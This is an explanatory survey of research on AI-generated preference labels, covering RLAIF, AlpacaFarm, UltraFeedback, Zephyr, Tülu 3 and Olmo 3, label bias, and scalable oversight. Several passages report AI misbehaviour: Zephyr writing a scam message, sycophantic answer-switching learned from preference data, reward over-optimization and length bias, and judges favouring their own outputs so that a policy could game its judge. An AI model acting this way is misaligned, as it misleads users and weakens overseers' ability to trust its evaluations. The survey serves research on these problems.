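Lee and colleagues compared the 78.0% with an earlier estimate that human raters agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of the summary data. The comparison probably favors the model, because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human rater was highly confident, and those should be easier to get right.

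### What human raters preferred

In the main test of the finished policies, three raters ranked the responses to each item from best to worst, without ties. For harmlessness, they instead marked each response separately as harmful or harmless, since many were equally safe. The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning. The figures in brackets are estimates of what the results would have been if all the responses had been the same length.

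| Measure | AI labels | Human labels | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to baseline | 71% (59%) | 73% (61%) | – |
| Helpfulness: preferred to baseline | 63% (61%) | 64% (61%) | – |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% (91%) | 76% (78%) | 64% (64%) |

The differences between AI and human labels on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant. This does not prove the two equal, but a large difference in quality is unlikely, because raters who compared the policies directly preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness. More than half of the advantage over the baseline on summaries seems to have come from length. Both trained policies wrote summaries of just over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the baseline. On a fourth dataset, the Stanford Human Preferences data, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement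 after the researchers corrected for length.

The AI labels did significantly better than human labels on harmlessness. But Google's raters only had to say whether a reply was harmful, so a model could score well by dodging the question, unlike in Anthropic's test. The result doesn't show whether the extra harmless replies helped the person asking.

Lee and colleagues also read the summaries. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details. One summary gave the writer's age as 20, which the post neither mentioned nor implied. The policy trained on AI labels was sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences. In a blind check of 70 examples, raters' scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence did not differ significantly between the two policies.

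Combining the two kinds of label brought no gain. On summaries, a policy whose reward model was trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and this difference was not significant either. Lee and colleagues suggest other ways to combine them, such as starting with AI feedback and then refining with human feedback, or using far more AI labels than human ones. They did not try sending people only the comparisons that were difficult for the judge, which would be closer to how other Google DeepMind researchers later favoured combining human and AI raters.

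### Six cents against 67

Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs less than a tenth as much as a human label, and they repeated this estimate on their conference slides. They calculated it for one comparison of two summaries, using September 2023 prices.

For the AI label they used OpenAI's prices for GPT-4, although PaLM 2 had done the labelling. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. The average prompt had 830 tokens and the average explanation 61, and the judge had to see both orders:

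2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) = $0.057, or about $0.06

For the human label, Google's researchers used Google Cloud's labelling service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, so each label cost $0.67. Labelling all 92,000 comparisons would cost roughly $62,000 with people and $5,500 with the model.

The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, the difference in price between experts and crowdworkers, and the work of setting up the AI judge. It also counts the prompt once for each order, although the procedure runs it twice, once for the explanation and once for the verdict. Paying for both runs at the listed prices would raise the cost of an AI label to about $0.11 and lower the ratio to about six. The saving is still large enough to explain the method's appeal when the resulting policies are equally good.

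### Judges no larger than the policy

In the main experiment, a large model labelled data for a much smaller one, so some of the improvement could be distillation. Lee and colleagues call training a reward model on AI labels "a form of model distillation". Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) later found, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, that fine-tuning models on GPT-4's own answers worked as well as or better than the usual pipeline, in which models learn from GPT-3.5's answers and then from GPT-4's feedback. Google did not run the equivalent test of training the small PaLM 2 model directly on summaries written by the large one.

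Lee and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the judge, PaLM 2 Extra-Small, was the same size as the policy. It agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 73.8% for PaLM 2 Small, which is between it and the large judge in size. Yet raters preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large judge. After the correction for length, both figures were 59%. Presumably many of the small judge's errors cancelled out over tens of thousands of labels, leaving a weak but usable signal.

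This was not quite a model supervising itself, because the judge had general training in following instructions while the policy had trained on Reddit summaries. According to the 2023 version, the summaries the judge rated also came from the original dataset creators' models, not from the policy.

The second experiment, direct RLAIF, removes the reward model altogether. A reward model learns from responses written before reinforcement learning begins, so its scores become less reliable as the policy changes. In direct RLAIF, the judge instead scores each new response from 1 to 10 during training. The researchers take its probability for each possible score and compute the average:

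score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge gives a summary a 20% chance of deserving a 6, a 50% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. The researchers rescale this score to between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward.

With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, the policy's summaries beat the baseline's 74% of the time. They beat summaries from the same-size experiment in 60% of direct comparisons, or 56% after correcting for length. On helpfulness, the judge was exactly the same model as the starting policy, and the trained policy beat that model 66% of the time, which Lee and colleagues call strict self-improvement.

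Direct RLAIF is the part of the study that least resembles replacing human labelers with AI, because people could hardly score every response during training. The cost argument is also weakest here, because a direct judge has to run throughout training, which is expensive if the model is large, while an ordinary AI judge labels each comparison only once. Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model for this reason.

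These experiments come closest to the oversight framing, since they show that a policy can improve without a more capable model to learn from. But the policy never started out more capable than its judge. Lee and colleagues had three sizes of PaLM 2 as judges and could have used the smallest to label for a larger policy, but every policy they trained was Extra-Small. In direct RLAIF, the policy improves while its judge stays fixed, so it may end up slightly more capable than the judge. The results don't show what would happen if the policy were much more capable and could find errors that its judge cannot detect.

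Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, reversed the sizes, using a judge with 125 million parameters to label the same Anthropic and Reddit data for policies with 1.3 billion to 13 billion. Those policies did about as well as policies trained on human labels, or better. However, Tao and Li had first trained the judge on human labels for part of the data, so it was applying what it had learned from people to comparisons that people could make themselves.

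### Human agreement as the target

The agreement rate counts raters' mistakes as correct answers. A researcher who uses it to choose between prompts would therefore reject a prompt that made the judge more accurate than the raters and pick one that made it copy their labels.

Lee and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt the measure. On all three tasks, the reward model trained on human labels predicted unseen human choices more accurately than the one trained on AI labels: 79.3% against 74.2% on summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% on helpfulness, and 72.1% against 69.7% on harmlessness. Yet the policies trained with AI labels tied with those trained with human labels on the first two tasks and did better on the third.

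In a further test, a better prompt raised the judge's agreement with people on summaries from 76.1% to 78.0%, and raters preferred the resulting policy to the one from the weaker prompt 59% of the time. But the preferred policy's reward model agreed with people less often than the other policy's reward model, 74.2% against 77.9%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the result.

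Tao and Li's small judge matched the human label only 60.6% of the time, and they examined the cases where the two differed. In 44.3% of those cases, a separate, larger reward model scored the judge's choice higher. One disagreement was over a question about which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The judge chose an answer recommending kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, while the human chose a reply that only asked the user to clarify. The larger reward model is another imperfect proxy, and it still scored the human's choice higher slightly more often than not. Even so, the finding suggests that an agreement rate counts many reasonable choices as errors.

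When an AI label differs from a human one, whether that is an error depends on why the human label mattered. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that developers rarely make this reason explicit. Annotators may be extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may be providing evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or, as a representative sample of the public, they may have some authority to decide how a system should behave.

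Coyne's paper is about human annotators, but its distinction between their roles also affects whether a model can replace them. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, a model can replace them once it matches that judgement better than they do. If they supply evidence about whether a summary is accurate, matching their labels is only as useful as their fact-checking is reliable. If they have authority, even a model that agreed with them perfectly could not replace them, because predicting how people would vote is different from letting them vote. Lee and colleagues' question makes most sense in the first case, or where annotators are reporting common tastes.

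Rating the final policies is a better test of AI labels than measuring their agreement with human labels, and it allowed AI labels to beat human ones on harmlessness. The ratings still depend on raters who can recognise the better response. That is reasonable to assume for a two-sentence summary of a Reddit post, but not for the tasks where people would most need help with supervision. For medicine, law and employment, where mistakes could do serious harm, Lee and colleagues recommend treating the preferences of carefully trained human experts as the gold standard, rather than proposing a stronger AI judge.

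## AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback: AI labels for university budgets

Google's comparison used human labels that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected and released. University researchers who wanted labels for other questions, or for newer models' answers, had to buy them, and most could not afford many. In 2023, two teams used OpenAI's models to do the labelling instead. In May, researchers at Stanford and the University of Toronto released AlpacaFarm, a simulator in which language models imitate crowdworkers. In October, a team led from Tsinghua University, with members at Tencent and other companies, released UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored about 250,000 answers.

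### A simulator for comparing training methods

Companies had published little about how training on feedback works, so Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* to let outsiders study it. Researchers had only recently learned that Davinci003 was the only model in OpenAI's instruction-following series trained with reinforcement learning. Davinci002 already worked well without it, so some people doubted that reinforcement learning mattered much.

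To settle a question like that, a researcher has to train models in several ways on the same kind of feedback and then have people compare the results. The AlpacaFarm team paid $3,000 for crowdworkers to label answers to 10,000 instructions, and another $242 for people to evaluate a single finished model.

AlpacaFarm uses AI labels for both steps. A researcher tries out methods in the simulator, picks the best one, and then trains the real model on human labels. Dubois and colleagues write that the goal is "not to train a good model with simulated data". The simulated labels therefore have to lead to the same conclusions as human labels, which means they also have to cause the same problems.

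### Thirteen annotators and deliberate errors

The team first tried a single GPT-4 prompt with guidelines and worked examples. It agreed with crowdworkers about as often as they agreed with one another, but it was too consistent. The researchers measured how often a label differed from the majority of three other labels from the same source. The rate was 35% for crowdworkers and only 10% for GPT-4.

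The researchers made two changes. To imitate the differences between people, they set up 13 simulated annotators, using several OpenAI models and varying the prompt format, the worked examples and the number of comparisons in each request. To imitate the inconsistency of a single person, they reversed 25% of the labels at random. If the 13 annotators together choose answer A with probability p, the final label favours A with probability

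0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

An answer that the annotators would choose 80% of the time is therefore preferred in 65% of the labels. The reversals halve every lead, but on average they don't change which answer is ahead.

The noise makes the reward model worse in roughly the way human labels do. When the team trained policies on human labels, people at first liked the results more as the reward model's scores rose. Past a certain point, the scores kept rising but people liked the results less, a pattern called over-optimization. Training on labels from the noisy annotators produced the same pattern.

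A researcher who relied on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. They would also have rated best-of-1,024 sampling, in which a model writes 1,024 answers and the reward model picks one, far above PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. With human labels, PPO came out ahead.

### Price, agreement and rankings

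The noisy labels cost $6 per 1,000, compared with $300 for labels from crowdworkers. For evaluation, Dubois and colleagues used the same 13 annotators without the reversals, at $12 per 1,000. These labels matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, while another crowdworker matched it 66% of the time.

One of the GPT-4 prompts reached 68% agreement. Google's researchers, who chose between prompts by agreement rate, would have preferred it, but the AlpacaFarm team passed it over because it lacked human variability. By the arithmetic above, the reversals should lower agreement further, from 65% to about 57.5%. The team had also screened the crowdworkers, keeping only the 16 of 34 who agreed with its own labels more than 70% of the time.

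A better test of a simulator is whether it ranks training methods correctly. The team trained LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, by several methods, using simulated labels and evaluation in one set of runs and human labels and evaluation in the other. The figures are the share of comparisons each model won against Davinci003.

| Method | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
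| Best-of-1,024 sampling | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (imitating its own best-of-n answers) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitating 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitating 10,000 example answers | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Imitating the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the models that imitated 52,000 and 10,000 examples. Spearman's rank correlation expresses this as a single number, where d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods:

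1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94

Dubois and colleagues give 0.98 as their main result. That figure also includes models they did not train, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 7B before any fine-tuning, which differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly. The 0.94 figure is fairer for a researcher choosing between methods, although it is based on only six methods.

The ranking carried over to human labels better than the scores did. In simulation, PPO lost to Davinci003 more often than it won, but with human labels and human raters, it won more often than it lost. The best training settings also differed between simulated and human feedback.

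The team then used the simulator's noisy labels to train a model for real users, which was not their intended purpose. Although these labels had been the best for comparing methods, they produced the worst model of the three kinds tested. People preferred the PPO model trained on them to Davinci003 only 43% of the time, no better than the 44% for the model before PPO. The figure was 50% with labels from a single consistent GPT-4 prompt and 55% with human labels.

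Dubois and colleagues contrast their aim with that of constitutional AI, which they describe as simulating human feedback to improve harmlessness and helpfulness. This description already treats AI feedback as a substitute for human annotation. But Bai and colleagues had kept human labels for helpfulness, and they wanted AI supervision partly for systems that people might be unable to judge.

### How GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback

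With AlpacaFarm, researchers still trained their final models on human labels. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) set out to replace those labels too. They argue that open-source developers had rarely used feedback training mainly because they lacked data. Existing human datasets were small or covered a single task, and larger ones were too expensive. At AlpacaFarm's price of $300 per 1,000, human labels for UltraFeedback's 340,025 comparisons would have cost about $102,000.

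UltraFeedback starts from 63,967 instructions drawn from six public collections. For each instruction, the team picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer, for a total of 255,864 answers. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and ChatGPT to much weaker open models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. It included strong and weak members of the same model family to keep a reward model from learning to associate one family's style with quality.

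GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- instruction-following: whether the answer keeps to the request
- truthfulness: whether it fits the facts and avoids contradicting itself
- honesty: whether it expresses doubt where the model doesn't know
- helpfulness: whether it is useful and informative

For each aspect, GPT-4 received a description of what each score meant. It saw all four answers together so that it would apply the same standard to each, and it had to explain its scores. In total, it gave just over a million scores. In a separate request, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer with suggestions for improving it.

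To train a reward model, the team averaged the four scores, giving truthfulness and helpfulness equal weight. An answer that scored 5 for instruction-following, 2 for truthfulness, 4 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness would average 4.0. It would beat a duller but accurate answer that scored 4, 5, 3 and 3, which would average 3.75. The separate scores remain in the dataset, so other researchers could weight truthfulness more heavily.

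UltraFeedback also uses written principles, but for a different purpose from Anthropic's. The team wrote one principle for each aspect and had GPT-4 write ten more like it. They then gave each model a randomly chosen principle before it answered, to make the answers more varied. In constitutional AI, the judge uses the principles to decide which answer to prefer, whereas UltraFeedback's judge uses scoring descriptions. These descriptions do define good answers, but Cui and colleagues present them as a way to make the scores consistent rather than as a statement of the values a model should have.

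### How well the scores predicted human choices

Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the scores and tested it on four datasets of human preferences. They trained another version on UltraFeedback and three of those datasets combined. Ziya, an earlier open reward model, had 7 billion parameters.

| Test set | UltraFeedback only | UltraFeedback and human data | Ziya |
|---|---|---|---|
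| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 66.7% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI's WebGPT answers | 65.1% | 65.2% | 61.8% |
| OpenAI's summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% | 60.3% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 68.4% | 73.7% | 57.0% |
| Average | 66.8% | 71.0% | 60.1% |

The model trained only on GPT-4's scores beat Ziya on every test, although the difference in model size may explain part of the gap. Adding human data improved results on the three datasets that supplied it but made almost no difference on WebGPT, which neither version had trained on. This suggests that the human labels mostly taught the model those particular raters' preferences.

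The team also asked three students to judge 400 pairs of answers, allowing ties. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, while the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. Random choices would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 matched the majority vote in 68.6% of cases, more often than any individual student matched the majority of the other judges.

GPT-4 was a less accurate judge of coding, mathematics and logic. An expert worked out the correct answers to these questions, and the results were close to the students' verdicts. GPT-4 had given the team's model too many losses.

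### Two meanings of "scalable"

Cui and colleagues, who built the best-known academic dataset of AI labels, were familiar with the idea of AI feedback as scalable oversight. They call AI feedback more scalable than human feedback because it costs less to collect and expand, and because its quality improves as the judging models become more capable. They name "human capability" as a bottleneck alongside time and labour. In their review of earlier work, they cite research on scalable oversight and say that human feedback is hard to apply to superhuman tasks because it relies on human ability. In their conclusion, they hope that AI feedback will become a reliable source of future AI oversight.

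But the experiments test only the claim about cost. GPT-4 provided all the labels, so the results can't show whether better judges produce better labels. The team measured quality mainly by how well the labels predicted human choices, a test with the same weakness as the agreement rate. GPT-4's ability, not the students', limited the results on the questions with correct answers.

### Zephyr and training without a reward model

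UltraFeedback spread quickly, helped by a new training method called direct preference optimization, or DPO, which removes two of the more laborious parts of RLHF. There is no separate reward model, and the policy writes no new answers during training. A developer needs only a fixed file of preferred and rejected answers. For each pair, the training penalty is

−ln σ(β[ln(P(chosen)/P₀(chosen)) − ln(P(rejected)/P₀(rejected))])

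where P is the probability the policy gives an answer, P₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β controls how strongly the policy is held to its starting point. At first the two models are identical and the penalty is 0.69. With β at 0.1, making the chosen answer ten times as likely and the rejected one ten times less likely reduces the penalty to 0.49.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used DPO and UltraFeedback to train a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. They first trained an open model, Mistral 7B, to imitate about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. Then, for each UltraFeedback instruction, they marked the answer with the highest average score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors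 and required no human annotation. They contrast this with the "enormous cost" of collecting human feedback for a model such as Meta's Llama 2 Chat.

Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions from members of the AlpacaFarm team, Zephyr won 90.6% of its comparisons and Llama 2 Chat won 92.7%. Zephyr was much weaker than the leading commercial models in mathematics and coding.

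UltraFeedback's comparisons seem to have helped the model in a way that its answers alone did not. When Tunstall and colleagues trained the model further to imitate the dataset's best answers, its MT-Bench score fell from 6.64 to 6.19. One round of DPO on the same dataset instead raised it to 7.00. They still describe every stage as distillation from a larger teacher. Later researchers dispute how much AI feedback adds to ordinary imitation.

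GPT-4 also judged both chat tests, so a model that had learned GPT-4's preferences would score well even where people disagreed with them. Tunstall and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study and note that GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it, as well as long answers that may be wrong.

These open projects also left out safety. When asked to write a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one offering a free iPhone in exchange for bank details, then added a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes. UltraFeedback's creators had deliberately excluded safety conversations. The projects used AI to label helpfulness, a job Anthropic had left to people, and dropped the harmlessness labels that Anthropic had automated.

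### Tülu 3 and the choice of judge

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, later produced AI labels on a larger scale with the University of Washington. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) adapted UltraFeedback's procedure for a family of open models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. They kept the four aspects and the scores from 1 to 5, updated the pool of answering models, and used GPT-4o as the judge. Adding answers from the model they were about to train also improved the results. The final datasets contained 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter version and 334,302 for the 70-billion one.

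In their tests, adding new instructions helped more than adding new labels to old ones. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining the same answers brought no improvement on average. Their own mix outperformed UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the small model and 3.3 for the larger one. They suspect the gap was wider for the larger model because it was already more capable than most of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers.

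They also reran existing datasets through their pipeline, including HelpSteer2, which has human preference labels. Models trained on the new versions outperformed those trained on the originals. But the pipeline had replaced the answers as well as the labels, so the improvement does not show that GPT-4o was the better annotator.

The researchers tested the judge separately by having five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback instructions and answers. The resulting policies' average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. The order broadly fits the claim that better judges give better labels, but the effect is small. Lambert and colleagues chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap and fast, the same reasons one would choose an annotation service.

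### AI preference data in 2026

Open models still use this kind of data, though some of the newer preference data needs no judge at all. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model family from the Allen Institute. The researchers first tried to modernise the UltraFeedback procedure with a better judge, GPT-4.1, and newer answering models, but the resulting models were worse than those trained on the preference data from the previous family, Olmo 2. They suspect that the answers had all become so good that the chosen and rejected ones differed too little. They solved the problem by always including weak models in the pool and by rejecting the worst answer instead of a random one.

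They combined these labels with pairs from a simpler method called delta learning. A large model, Qwen3 32B, writes the chosen answer, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family writes the rejected one. Nobody judges either answer, on the assumption that the larger model's is usually better. Judged and unjudged pairs each make up almost half of the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version. The version that reasons at length before answering uses only unjudged pairs. Both datasets still include tens of thousands of instructions from UltraFeedback.

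Studies from 2026 disagree about how much the judge is worth. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, by Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich, treats the cost of annotation as the main obstacle and tries to spend fewer labels. For each instruction, 30 open models write answers, and a reward model estimates how good each answer is and how uncertain that estimate is. One version of the method then sends the judge the pair with the largest plausible gap:

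gap = (estimate for A + its margin) − (estimate for B − its margin)

If A's estimate is 3 and B's is 1, each with a margin of 0.5, the gap between A's highest value and B's lowest is 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. The judge's verdict updates the reward model before the next batch. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way did better than models trained on 60,000 pairs chosen by UltraFeedback's rule. The method saves labels rather than computing power, since all 30 models still have to write answers.

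Melikidze and colleagues use a language model as the judge in these experiments so that they can compare ways of choosing pairs on a large scale, much as AlpacaFarm's creators had done for training methods. They say they do not aim to replace human judgement fully. Delta learning, which needed no labels, produced slightly better policies than their own methods when they trained with DPO. However, it produced much worse reward models, and its policies lost their advantage under two other training algorithms.

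*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports a less favourable result for unjudged pairs. The older preference mix from Olmo 2 raised a small Qwen model's average benchmark score by 3.2 points, while five datasets that each paired a strong model's responses with a weak model's raised it by an average of 0.6 points.

Unjudged pairs can also pass on unwanted habits. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked Olmo 3 factual questions it could answer correctly and then told it that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Training on the unjudged pairs alone raised the figure to 35%, while the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less than half of the original increase. The large Qwen model switches under such pressure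 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, and Olmo 3 learned this difference even though the data contained no examples of it. Blank and colleagues attribute the judged pairs' smaller effect to the mixture of models that wrote the answers. GPT-4.1 could hardly have filtered out the habit, since no single answer showed it.

UltraFeedback remains a standard research dataset. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies how often language-processing papers use antithesis, and examines UltraFeedback and three other open preference datasets as possible sources of the habit. Some of the models that generated UltraFeedback's answers were told to be honest, so the researchers can also test how that instruction affects a model's style.

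### A judge much stronger than the policy

In most of these projects, developers trained small open models with help from a much more capable commercial one.

| Project | Judge | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 and other OpenAI models | LLaMA 7B |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | UltraLM, 13 billion parameters |
| Zephyr | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 8 to 405 billion parameters |
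| Olmo 3 Instruct | GPT-4.1, for about half the pairs | Olmo 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters |

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that AlpacaFarm assumes access to an oracle, their term for a model much more powerful than the ones under study. They note that researchers may have access to one but developers of state-of-the-art models will not, and they suggest studying what happens when the same model is both simulator and learner.

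A university team that wants a better small chatbot has no reason to give up a strong judge. GPT-4 could recognise better answers than LLaMA 7B could write, and the team could buy its labels for a fraction of a cent each. Oversight researchers worry about the reverse case, in which the model being trained is more capable than its judge.

The largest version of Tülu 3 comes closest to an exception. The finished 405-billion-parameter model averaged 80.7 on the team's benchmarks. GPT-4o averaged 81.6, though the version tested was slightly newer than the one that served as the judge. Preference training had raised the Tülu model's average from 77.5 to 79.6, so AI labels still helped a policy that was nearly as capable as its judge. But its score on competition mathematics problems fell from 63.4 to 59.9 during preference training. That score rose to 67.3 only after Lambert and colleagues trained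 the model with a program that checked its final answers.

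## Studies of errors in AI labels and of when humans are still needed

Once a developer trains on GPT-4o's labels instead of a crowdworker's, any difference between the two can become a flaw in the trained model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state the substitution formally in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a survey for statisticians. Ordinary RLHF estimates the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B. RLAIF puts a model's probability in its place:

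P_human(A preferred to B, given the prompt) → P_AI(A preferred to B, given the prompt)

Liu and colleagues then ask how well the AI probability matches the human one, and how its bias affects later training. A good deal of research, much of it from universities, addresses one of these questions.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose a developer collects labels on pairs of answers in which one answer is better. Human raters pick the better answer 65% of the time, whatever the answers look like, and they make their mistakes independently. An AI judge picks the better answer 95% of the time when the two are about equally long, but it consistently favors longer answers. In the one pair in five where the worse answer is much longer, the judge picks the better one only 30% of the time.

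| | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on pairs of similar length | 65% | 95% |
| Correct when the worse answer is much longer | 65% | 30% |
| Correct overall | 65% | 82% |
| Lead the reward model learns for a better, much shorter answer | +0.62 | −0.85 |

The last row comes from the usual formula linking scores to choices. A 65% chance of choosing the better answer corresponds to a score lead of ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62 points.

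The AI judge is much more accurate per label. But while a single human label is wrong 35% of the time, the majority of 25 human labels is wrong only about 6% of the time, and the majority of 1,000 almost never. Human mistakes shrink the better answer's lead without reversing it. Collecting more AI labels only reinforces the reward model's higher score for the long, bad answer.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has low bias, while AI preference data has little noise but high bias. He adds that AI data is easier to start with but can have unintended effects on the model. AlpacaFarm had already measured less noise in GPT-4's labels than in crowdworkers'.

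Reinforcement learning can make the bias matter more. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward model's error on the responses the policy learns to write matters more than its average accuracy on the labelled pairs. In the example, only one pair in five had a long, bad answer, but a policy that earns reward for length will write more of them. They suggest averaging several reward models or subtracting a penalty where the score is uncertain, but neither would help much if every judge confidently preferred longer answers.

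Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent, in *HRLAIF*, had GPT-3.5 label nine responses to each of 18,500 prompts. After training, the model's responses improved in style but became less correct. Human evaluators preferred them more often than before, although the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58%.

People checked samples of the AI labels and found them 78% accurate on open questions, 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 tended to rate detailed, well-presented answers highly even when they were wrong. The team then gave it the standard answers so it could separate right responses from wrong ones before comparing their reasoning. Accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice. Training on these labels, plus some extra training on harmful prompts, left satisfaction 2.08% above its starting point. The improved labels cost ¥0.35 per prompt,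 compared with roughly ¥150 for human labels.

A current model would catch far more of those wrong answers than GPT-3.5 did, but the case still shows why a rise in human preference is poor evidence that a judge's labels are sound.

### How much the feedback adds to imitation

AI labels can also get credit for an improvement that came from somewhere else. Zephyr, for example, imitated GPT-3.5 before training on GPT-4's labels, and Sharma and colleagues suspected that such labels helped mainly because GPT-4 was the better model. They took one set of prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT, and trained several open models in three ways:

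- imitating GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts
- imitating GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then training with DPO on GPT-4's labels for the other 90%
- imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts

Feedback from GPT-4 raised most models' win rates more than ten percentage points above what they reached by imitating GPT-3.5, but imitating GPT-4 worked as well or better for every model. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the first stage of training, its labels added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern when they used Claude instead of GPT-4.

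The researchers set up the experiment to favour feedback. Each labelled pair included an answer from the model that had supplied the first-stage answers, because this worked better than pairing two of the policy's own answers. One model, using the same prompt for both tasks, supplied the training labels and judged the final test.

A small simulation suggests why imitation did so well. It uses 100 possible answers ranked by quality, with the teacher's clustered around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Even with 500,000 labelled pairs of its own answers, the student improves less than it would by copying the teacher, because it produces few good answers to reinforce. Sharma and colleagues expect feedback to do better when the student already produces some answers above the teacher's level.

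The base model mattered too. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of its comparisons after training on labelled pairs of its own answers, and 68.5% after training on pairs from Llama 7B. Llama won only 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's.

These results are a serious objection to using AI labels for distillation. If a developer can get GPT-4's answers, training on them may be simpler and cheaper than collecting GPT-4's labels, especially as a judge has to read two answers to produce one label. The objection is weaker for oversight, because a developer whose policy is already the best model available has no better answers to copy, and feedback may be the only way to improve it. Sharma and colleagues call AI feedback "a compelling avenue for scalable oversight". They also caution against extending their result to human feedback, since people usually find it easier to compare answers than to write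 good ones.

### Judges that favour their own answers

In constitutional AI, the judge and the policy were closely related models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether such a judge is neutral. Bowman was also the lead author of Anthropic's 2022 paper on scalable oversight, so some research on label errors comes from people who work on oversight.

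The researchers took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets. Each article came with a human-written summary, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B also summarized it. Each model then judged its own summaries against the others without being told who had written them. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders to offset the models' position bias.

All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, and differences in quality alone can't explain this. If two judges agreed about quality, their average confidence in their own summaries over the other's would add up to 1. If GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to Llama's with an average confidence of 0.7, and Llama preferred its own to GPT-4's with an average of 0.6, the sum would be 1.3, so on some articles each judge would have to be favouring itself. The real sums also exceeded 1.

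GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognise their own writing, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers also labelled each summary with an author's name but swapped the names. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summaries labelled as their own.

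This is good evidence that recognition contributes to the preference, though Panickssery and colleagues do not call it proof. The evidence for Llama 2 is weaker because it reversed 89% of its choices when the order of the options changed.

They warn that in constitutional AI and reward modeling, a judge that scores similar models too generously supervises them less strictly, and that repeated training on its feedback could amplify the bias. In the worst case they describe, a policy built on the same model as its judge could ignore the written feedback and optimize directly for whatever it shares with the judge.

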